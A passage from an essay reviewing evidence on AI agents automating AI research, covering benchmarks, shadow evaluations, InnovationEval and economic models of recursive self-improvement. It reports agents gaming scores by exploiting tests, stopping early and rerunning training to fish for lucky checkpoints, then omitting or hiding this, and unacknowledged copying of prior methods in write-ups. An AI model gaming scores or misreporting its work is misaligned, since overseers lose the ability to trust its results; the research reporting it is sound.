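|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| Best human methods | – | 42.6 |

The human average is below 50 because different methods win in different settings. Claude beat the best human methods in two of the 12 areas, robotics and optimization, but none of the five models tested beat them overall. The agents had only three test runs per task, far fewer than in the speedruns. When Lyu and colleagues allowed much more searching on a few tasks, scores rose on the simpler ones and then leveled off. On a harder task, scores stayed below that of the best human method. When the researchers hid one of the three settings during an automated search, scores on the visible settings held steady or rose, while the score on the hidden one got worse.

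Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents find tuning easier than invention. When agents were told to optimize an existing method instead of inventing one, the weaker models scored higher, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same under both instructions. The difference may shrink as models improve, or Claude may have been doing much the same thing in both cases, since experts who read the submissions noted that it favored careful tuning even when asked for something new. The experts also found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had seen, and that new mechanisms were rare and seldom came with a reason why they should work.

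Another experiment used five tasks about pretraining language models, where checking an idea takes a lot of computing power. Agents could normally test their ideas in three full-size runs. Lyu and colleagues instead let them divide the computing power of two of those runs among smaller trials however they chose, as a researcher with limited computing power would. Most agents did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of computing power and its score still fell, while GPT-5.4 used little of its allowance and was the only one to improve. The final score was still calculated mechanically, but the agents now had to decide which small trials would be informative.

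These results come from models released in the first half of 2026, and Prime Intellect's table suggests that results can change a lot in a generation or two. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026), by August the developers of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max were including a 30-task version of the benchmark in their release announcements. The report describes the top scores as rising but still far from the maximum.

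### Who chose the goal and built the check

| Test | Who chose the goal? | Who built the check? | What did the AI decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up test | Anthropic | Anthropic | How to rewrite the code |
| Autoresearch | Karpathy | Karpathy | Which changes to try |
| NanoGPT speedrun, by steps | The contest's organizers | Prime Intellect, adapting the contest's rules | Which changes to try, and how often to test them |
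| Weak-to-strong study | Wen and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Hypotheses, experiments and methods |
| PostTrainBench | The benchmark's authors | The benchmark's authors, using existing tests | Data, training method and use of time |
| MLS-Bench | Lyu and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues, using published methods for comparison | The design of one component |
| Riemann hypothesis | Mathematicians, long before AI | The developers of Lean | Much of the proof, with Alpöge's guidance |

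In every case, people chose the goal and built the check, so these results don't show whether agents would choose a worthwhile goal themselves. Kirgis and colleagues went further and gave agents open-ended questions from unpublished papers.

Building the check took more than writing a scoring program. Prime Intellect tightened its rules after agents in earlier runs exploited the statistical test or stopped experiments too soon. Lyu and colleagues accepted a task only if the human methods achieved their published performance on it. Wen and colleagues repeatedly patched their scoring environment as agents kept finding new ways around it.

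Building a check can be well worth that effort, because any number of agents can then use it. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in safety research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can pursue without gaming them. If that happens, people would spend less time solving research problems and more time turning them into problems that a machine can score. Simon thought this preparation took most of the effort.

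## How well do AI agents do when the research is open-ended?

Testing agents on open-ended research is hard because work that can't be checked mechanically is hard to grade. Agents did badly in the two most direct tests so far. AI companies report better results when their own staff use agents, but mostly on shorter tasks, and often with an AI model doing the grading.

### Questions from unpublished papers

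One test is to have an AI system write papers and submit them to a conference whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. In 2025 a system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and that reviewers are inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

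Kirgis and colleagues devised what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a good paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

They used two papers that research groups had submitted to NeurIPS in 2026:

- The Personas paper asked whether a language model's "personality" can be broken down into separate traits that researchers can measure and adjust by changing the model's parameters.
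- The TabPFN paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. When new data stop resembling the examples such a model has seen, its predictions get worse without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, without access to the correct answers, and stay silent when the data had changed harmlessly.

The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a program for operating agents. It had $3,000 to spend on model usage, separate credits for GPUs, access to the web and six days, including a one-day extension. Its task was to write a paper good enough for a top AI conference. The authors gave these grades:

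| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Both reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and found the papers very hard to read. The TabPFN agent had tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

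The agents had reasonable ideas, though. Both reviewers said that the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents also handled the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed GPU machines. The only technical problem people had to fix for them was a bug in OpenClaw. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

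In these two projects, the agents did well at proposing initial ideas and at the engineering. They failed at designing a fair test of each idea and at deciding what to do after a disappointing result. This differs from the division of labor people often imagine, in which humans supply the ideas and agents carry them out.

### Five ways the agents went wrong

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures:

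1. The agents misjudged how good the work had to be. They tested hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.
2. They responded to criticism without creativity. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.
3. They didn't go back and start again. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left.
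4. They managed time and money poorly. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.
5. They lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

The last two failures also occur on tasks with a fixed score. Kirgis and colleagues note that testers on PostTrainBench had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *InnovatorBench* that older models were impatient and managed resources poorly on scorable research tasks. These failures seem to come from long projects in general, and better memory or software might fix them even if research judgment doesn't improve.

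The first three are closer to what people mean by a lack of judgment. The Personas agent resembled the art students who settled early on what to draw. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, noticed that each time the agent dropped a hypothesis, it moved on to a narrower and duller one. The TabPFN agent changed its assignment, as Goel's designers did, but it replaced the hard question of how to build an alarm with the easier claim that nobody could build one. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they required a paper and didn't include an option to give up.

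The study's coauthors disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents stuck to their early conclusions. If the agents did stick to early conclusions, they might do better by handing the question to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the failed attempts. The agents in the study could have done this, since they often started helper agents for other jobs, but they rarely did. If the problem is a lack of creativity, a fresh copy would probably run out of ideas at the same point.

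The AI reviewers' performance gives little reason to think that using them better would solve the problem. The agents' own reviewer correctly declined to recommend acceptance through about fifteen rounds of revision, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right just as often. It was also too lenient, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected firmly. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

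### Limits of the shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with a different model and different software, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex. This agent improved on the first by finding a dataset in which real-world data had changed over time. But like the first agent, it ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It also mismanaged its budget, though in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. So the failures weren't peculiar to Claude or OpenClaw.

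Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the study. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two members of the core team, acknowledge that they are known for the view that runaway progress through self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. To limit the effect of their views, the team included people who disagreed with them, and it published the reviews. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept".

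Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the agents' own AI reviewer also rejected the papers, and breaking the page limit would have been enough to disqualify them. How far the agents fell short of human researchers is less clear, because the original authors had worked for months with far more computing power, and nobody gave human researchers the same six days. Many competent researchers would fail to write a top conference paper in that time, but they would probably have kept looking for new approaches after 14 hours, when the agents stopped.

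Opus 4.8 also wasn't the best model available. Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, did much better in Prime Intellect's speedrun, but Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test it because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The way they ran Opus 4.8 mattered too. In trial runs with extended reasoning switched off, its papers were so poor that the team didn't send them to the authors.

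### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval left the method open but gave agents a score, unlike the shadow evaluations, which gave them only a question. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking agents to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

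Owen and Bye measured each agent's improvement as a share of the improvement that SDPO made:

*share of gain = (agent's score − starting score) ÷ (SDPO's score − starting score)*

Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. If the starting method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's method would score 53.5 on the generous reading and 51.5 at equal training time. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had access to. The full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), gives Fable 5's figure as 2%, which is no useful improvement. If Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 affected this test, the result may understate what the model could do.

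Both agents described their work misleadingly. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs to get a higher score by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described elaborate mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

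By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and a supervising agent caught five cases in which its helpers had invented or misreported results. One possible reason for the difference is that InnovationEval gave its agents a score to raise. A fixed score gives an agent a clear goal, but the agent may find ways to raise it without doing better research. People then have to check every result, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

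GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so their runs became an accidental test of how well models carry out an idea they already know. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but abandoned it after several negative experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper.

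Fable 5.1's failure is especially informative because the idea it abandoned was good, as the people who developed SDPO had already shown. The agents in the shadow evaluations may have thrown away good ideas in the same way, after tests that were too weak to judge them. So having ideas and executing them aren't fully separate abilities, because a researcher who can't tell a bad idea from a badly run experiment will lose good ideas, wherever they come from.

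A clear goal and a mechanical score were not enough for agents to do well on InnovationEval. But agents did very well in Anthropic's study of ten kinds of misbehavior, which also had a fixed score and an open method. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and that starting the agents with human ideas didn't improve their results.

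The amount of compute each trial needs may explain part of the difference. Each attempt in the misbehavior study trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, so 3,000 GPU-hours would allow about 6,000 attempts. If an attempt took 100 GPU-hours, the same budget would allow only 30, and the agent would have to choose them well. The goals also differed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents could succeed by refining published techniques, while InnovationEval compared agents with a single successful invention. That standard is demanding, because most human attempts to invent a training method also fall short of SDPO.

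### Anthropic's open-ended sessions

Anthropic's figures look much better than these results. The company sorts its employees' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, by difficulty. The hardest category is open-ended problems, which have no clear specification and leave the engineer unsure what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on these problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

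Anthropic's example of an open-ended problem is a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting after another until it found that an obscure debugging option caused the crash. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

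This is impressive, and finding the cause was an ill-structured problem because nobody could have written down the steps in advance. But recognizing success was well structured, since the goal was obvious and everyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing. The TabPFN agent had no comparable way to tell whether it was finished. Some of Anthropic's open-ended sessions may have lacked one too, but the 76% figure includes both those sessions and problems like the crash.

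A Claude model also decided which sessions had succeeded, counting those where Claude had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections. That test is sensible for fixing a crash, but in research it could miss the most important failures, because a user may accept an analysis and discover weeks later that it was wrong. Anthropic adds that shifts in what employees ask for can change the success rate in the short term. Employees also choose what to give Claude, and presumably avoid problems they expect it to fail on.

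Still, the judge and easier tasks probably don't explain all of a 50-point rise in six months. Agents seem to be getting much better at vague problems with recognizable solutions. Such problems are common in AI research and can include monitoring a training run or explaining a sudden drop in a score.

### Choosing a better next step

Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment directly. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It then carried out the following steps:

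1. Find a moment when the researcher took a detour that sent the session off course before it recovered.
2. Show a model only the work up to that moment, and ask what it would do next.
3. Ask a separate Claude, which can see how the session ended, whether the model or the researcher had the better next step.

In 129 such moments, the judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) 51% of the time and the one from Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) 64% of the time.

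Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so there was a better option to find. The 64% figure therefore doesn't mean that Claude had better judgment than the researchers in 64% of all their decisions. Anthropic acknowledges this, and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

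To illustrate how the selection affects the two figures, suppose researchers make a strong move in half of their decisions and a detour in the other half. A model that won 20% of the first group and 64% of the second would win 42% overall. It would win more than half of the time only if fewer than about 32% of the researchers' moves were strong. Real sessions also contain many ordinary decisions that belong to neither group, so the overall figure could be higher or lower.

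The judge introduces other problems. It could see the results of the researcher's choice but had to imagine those of the model's suggestion, which nobody carried out. An untested plan can easily look better than a real experiment that ran into unexpected trouble. A Claude judge might also favor suggestions that resemble its own. The 20% result rules out a judge that always prefers Claude, but a smaller bias could remain. *MLRC-Bench* gives some reason for caution, since it found with older models that an AI judge's ratings of how innovative a method was didn't match how well the method performed.

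The comparison between models is more trustworthy, since every model was tested on the same moments and scored by the same kind of judge. But with 129 moments, the 64% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the 13-point improvement is suggestive but imprecise.

A model that can usually suggest a better step when a researcher is about to go wrong would still be a valuable adviser, provided the researcher could tell when to listen to it. But choosing one step is easier than running a project. The models in Anthropic's test were seeing somebody else's work for the first time, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to notice that their own work had gone wrong, with days of earlier decisions to defend. Anthropic's researchers also chose the problem in every case, so the test doesn't measure whether Claude can pick a problem worth investigating.

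### How much help do agents need?

Success rates don't show how much help agents got from people. At OpenAI, success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, people stepped in during more than half.

An intervention could mean rescuing an agent from a serious mistake, or just telling it which of two acceptable designs the researcher preferred. A rescue would show that the agent lacked an ability, while stating a preference would show only that the researcher hadn't specified the whole goal at the start. That is normal in ill-structured work, and Simon's architect would also go back to the client with questions. To find out how much of the steering was necessary, OpenAI would need to sort the interventions by type and let some agents finish without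 any.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. An employee's work has to meet all of them, so somebody must still find and fix the models' mistakes.

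The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that required judgment. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, Astra set such a low limit on how much the tested models could write that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, whereas most of the scientists Dunbar watched would have suspected the method first.

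*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to be careful with AI judges.

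Epoch AI removes tasks from the test once a model can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. This makes it less surprising that no model passed any of the remaining tasks. The test also covers the work of one organization that studies AI, which differs from the work of a company that trains large models.

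### Does structure predict success?

The table arranges these results by the three properties of a well-structured task. The entries for the properties are rough judgments.

| Test | Is the goal given? | Can a machine check success? | Is the check quick and cheap? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of misbehavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agents beat experienced researchers |
| InnovationEval | Yes | Yes | Probably not | At most 15% of the human method's gain |
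| TabPFN paper | Mostly | Partly | Partly | 1 out of 6 |
| Personas paper | As a broad question | No | No | 2 out of 6 |
| Anthropic's open-ended sessions | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | 76% success, according to an AI judge |
| Epoch AI's own work | Yes | Mostly not | No | Best model met 82% of requirements, but no task was good enough |

If a problem counts as well-structured whenever it has a goal and a mechanical check, then structure doesn't predict these results well, because InnovationEval had both and the agents still failed. The results fit better if the check must also be quick and inexpensive. But the tests used different models, budgets and standards of success, so other explanations could fit just as well.

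Task length only partly explains how well agents do. The agents in the weak-to-strong study worked for five days and succeeded, while those in the shadow evaluations had six days and made their worst decisions in the first 14 hours. Kirgis and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which an older Claude model with a similar setup built and published an iPhone app without help. That job was long, but a developer can see whether an app works. Length does seem to affect how much help an agent needs, as OpenAI's data on interventions suggest, and whether it still follows its instructions at the end.

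The amount of context a task requires probably matters for Epoch AI's work, since an employee knows the organization's style and readers. But Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style. Missing information doesn't explain the shadow evaluations well either, because the agents had the relevant background, access to published research, and reviewers who told them what was wrong. They had trouble deciding which of many criticisms mattered most.

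Novelty is the most serious rival explanation. Agents did well when they could refine published techniques, as in the misbehavior study, and badly when InnovationEval required a new one. A well-structured task is often one that people have solved many times before, so the two explanations tend to lead to the same predictions, but they differ in two cases. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude was new, and a computer could check every step. SDPO was not new to GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1, but they couldn't match its results. Both cases suggest that novelty isn't the whole explanation, though the first can't settle the matter because mathematics differs from machine learning in so many ways.

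Researchers could separate the explanations by giving one group of agents a program that scores their work and having another group work without it, using the same model, time and budget. The TabPFN question would suit this experiment, since a program could score an alarm by how often it goes off at the right moment. If the group with the program did much better, the lack of such a program would be a large part of the problem. If both groups failed, it would be more likely that agents can't yet come up with the necessary ideas, or can't test them fairly.

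For automation, the rate of improvement matters as much as the present gap. Anthropic's success rate on open-ended sessions rose from 26% to 76% in six months, and scores on its next-step test also rose from one generation of models to the next. The best score on Epoch AI's own work rose from 65% to 82% in less than a month, although Epoch AI may have changed the tasks in between. Agents are clearly getting better at work that isn't fully specified. But the steepest of these increases was graded by an AI judge on problems that often have recognizable solutions, and the newest models in InnovationEval had an advantage because they probably knew the answer. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their shadow evaluations with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, which would better test whether agents are improving at research that only an expert can grade.

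## How much would a remaining human share slow progress?

If agents take over all of AI research except some decisions that people still make at today's speed, the speedup depends on how large the human share is and whether extra automated work can substitute for it. Over a longer period, the speedup also depends on whether the human share shrinks as AI improves.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that when one part of a computation is sped up, the other parts limit how much faster the whole becomes. The same arithmetic applies to a research project. Suppose a 100-day project consists of 90 days of work that agents can do and 10 days of human judgment. If agents are 100 times faster than people, their part takes 0.9 days and the whole project takes 10.9 days, which is only about 9 times faster.

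In general, if a share p of the work becomes k times faster, the new time is (1 − p) + p/k of the old one, and the speed-up is the inverse of that:

*speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)*

| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if that share becomes 100 times faster | Speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 100 |

Automating half of the work at most doubles the pace, however fast the agents are. If 90% is automated and the agents are already 100 times faster than humans, making them even faster adds little, but reducing the human share from 10% to 5% nearly doubles the pace.

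In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan use Amdahl's law to argue that, if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts of research that suit AI would speed up the whole only slightly. That is right if those parts make up half of the work, but if they make up 90%, the overall speed-up is about ninefold.

At ten times the present pace, AI would advance as much in five weeks as it now does in a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third every year. At the faster pace, ten years of that progress would happen in one year and reduce the computing power needed by a factor of about 59,000. The paper also cites a 2025 survey about effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for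 better algorithms. Experts gave a median 20% chance that its growth would become three times faster by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%. So even if judgment remains a bottleneck, AI progress could become much faster than almost anyone in that survey expected.

The human part may not stay at 10 days, though. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck to growth is the cost of human verification. If checking the agents' work adds 5 days to the project, the speed-up falls from 9 to about 6. If AI advice instead halves the time people need for their decisions, the speed-up rises to about 17.

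### When automated work can replace human work

Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, so running a hundred times as many experiments can't shorten the 10 days of judgment. But a team might plan less and test more ideas. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is near zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When it is above 1, a large amount of one input can mostly make up for a lack of the other.

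A production function is a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs yields. The version with a constant elasticity and a 10% weight on human work is:

*output = (0.1 × H^ρ + 0.9 × M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ*

H is the amount of human work and M the amount of automated work. Both start at 1, as does output. Suppose M rises to 100 while H stays at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/100), or 9.2, the same as under Amdahl's law. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.1 + 0.9 × 10)², or 83. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes H^0.1 × M^0.9.

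| Elasticity | Output with 100 times more automated work | Output with unlimited automated work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 63 | No limit |
| 2 | 83 | No limit |

The third premise of the argument about ill-structured problems is that nobody can skip the ill-structured part or replace it with something else. This therefore amounts to claiming that the elasticity is below 1. If it were 1 or above, people could still be doing their 10% and hardly slow progress.

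This formula keeps the amount of human work at its old level, but people who no longer write code could spend that time on judgment. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the ceiling in that case. If only people can do a share s of the tasks, and they all concentrate on those tasks, research output can reach at most (1/s)^(1/(1−σ)) times what they would produce without AI. For a human share of 10%, the ceiling is 10 with no substitution (σ = 0), 100 at σ = 0.5 and about 370 at σ = 0.61. Reaching the ceiling would take unlimited AI labor.

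The result depends heavily on the elasticity, and Tadepalli says nobody has estimated it for AI and human researchers. He uses 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's model of automation, and notes that similar models use 0.5 and 0.67. These numbers are based on studies of how machines replace workers in the economy as a whole. *GATE* (2025), which describes Epoch AI's model, acknowledges that a single constant is a considerable simplification and the real pattern probably changes over time.

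The closest evidence from AI companies concerns whether computing power and staff can substitute for each other, and doesn't measure whether AI can replace human judgment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity of substitution from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The estimate is 2.58 using computing power itself, and about zero using the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that companies could run with it. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But the largest models grew so quickly that each large experiment became more expensive relative to researchers. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that staff couldn't replace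 them.

There may be no single elasticity of substitution for human judgment, because some judgments are easier to replace with experiments than others. A hundred automatic trials can easily replace a researcher's feel for the right learning rate, but a company can't settle what kind of assistant it ought to build by running more trials.

### O-rings and weak links

In Amdahl's law, the human part of the work is slow but done correctly. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model covers the case in which one bad step spoils the product. As *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains, Kremer named it after a kind of seal, the O-ring, because a faulty one played a part in the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

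The model multiplies the quality of all the steps together. If a project has ten steps and each is 99% as good as it could be, the result is worth about 90% of its potential (0.99^10). If one step drops to 50%, the result is worth about 46%, and perfecting the other nine only raises it to 50%. The TabPFN agent had this problem because its engineering was competent but its conclusion didn't follow from its experiments.

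According to the O-ring model, good judgment becomes more valuable as agents get better at everything else. If nine of a project's ten steps are at 80%, improving the tenth from 50% to 99% adds about 7% of the project's potential value. If the nine are at 99%, the same improvement adds 45%. But a research program can survive many failed projects, unlike a shuttle with one failed seal. The model fits research best when nobody can tell the failed projects from the successful ones.

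Economists use the term "weak links" for steps that hold back the rest. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) applied the idea to AI. According to the summary of their paper in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI could replace people in generating ideas, and growth could in principle become infinite, but the sectors that are hard to improve would hold it back. This is an example of the Baumol effect, in which the work machines can't do takes up a growing share of the total cost as they make other work cheap, much as judgment takes up more of researchers' hours once agents write the code.

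Charles Jones has since used the history of computing to argue that weak links strongly limit growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his estimate that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. Over the same period, the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

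*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti suggests AI will raise output by only 4% by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner.

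These forecasts cover the whole economy, including building houses and caring for patients. An agent can run machine-learning experiments entirely on a computer, so AI research may have fewer weak links than the economy as a whole, and they may disappear sooner. Jones's arithmetic still applies to the weak links that remain, and he gives choosing a hypothesis as an example.

### A fixed human share and a shrinking one

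With recursive self-improvement, better AI can take over more tasks as well as do its existing tasks faster. If the human share stays at 10%, Amdahl's law limits research to ten times its original pace. Progress would then gradually slow, because each improvement takes more research than the last. But if the human share falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the limit rises from 10 to 20 to 40 times the original pace, and it can keep rising without the human share ever reaching zero.

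Even if the remaining human share eventually limits progress, the limit may matter little for a long time. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* argues that an economy can grow at double-digit rates for years or decades as automation spreads, before bottleneck tasks constrain it.

Tadepalli estimates how quickly the human share of AI research could shrink, using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half of the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on how work is spread over long and short tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. At that rate, a human share of 10% would fall below 1% in about 11 months.

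The 60% figure isn't very reliable. It comes from the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours when timed. If Tadepalli includes tasks that took more than one hour, the figure falls to about 30%.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. Tadepalli's model also ranks tasks only by length. It therefore treats an agent that can complete an eight-hour programming task as able to do any shorter task, including a ten-minute decision about which project to drop. If people have to keep making some of those decisions no matter how long the programming tasks agents can complete, the human share will stop falling and the ceiling will remain. So the model can't show whether judgment will remain a bottleneck, because it assumes that judgment will be automated at the same rate as other work.

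### When progress accelerates

Even if AI research needed no people, progress might not accelerate, because the research could get harder faster than the AI researchers improved. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

The usual way to study this is a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, for instance how much a given amount of computing power can achieve, and let R be research effort. Then, leaving out a constant:

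*growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β*

If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as software improves. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R grows in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). This rate increases over time if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

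The number r, called the returns to research, is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took 12 months and researchers never duplicated each other's work.

| Returns to research (r) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
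| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Tadepalli objects that this model treats all researchers as interchangeable. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates how efficiently AI does the tasks it can do from how many tasks it can do. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of total research effort does two things:

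- It makes AI more than twice as efficient at the tasks it already does.
- It shrinks the human share enough to more than double the ceiling on research output.

He estimates from recent data that each doubling made AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raised the ceiling about 11-fold. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. This isn't a 49% probability, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. That would make the human share the lesser obstacle, but only if it shrinks as quickly on tasks without automatic scoring.

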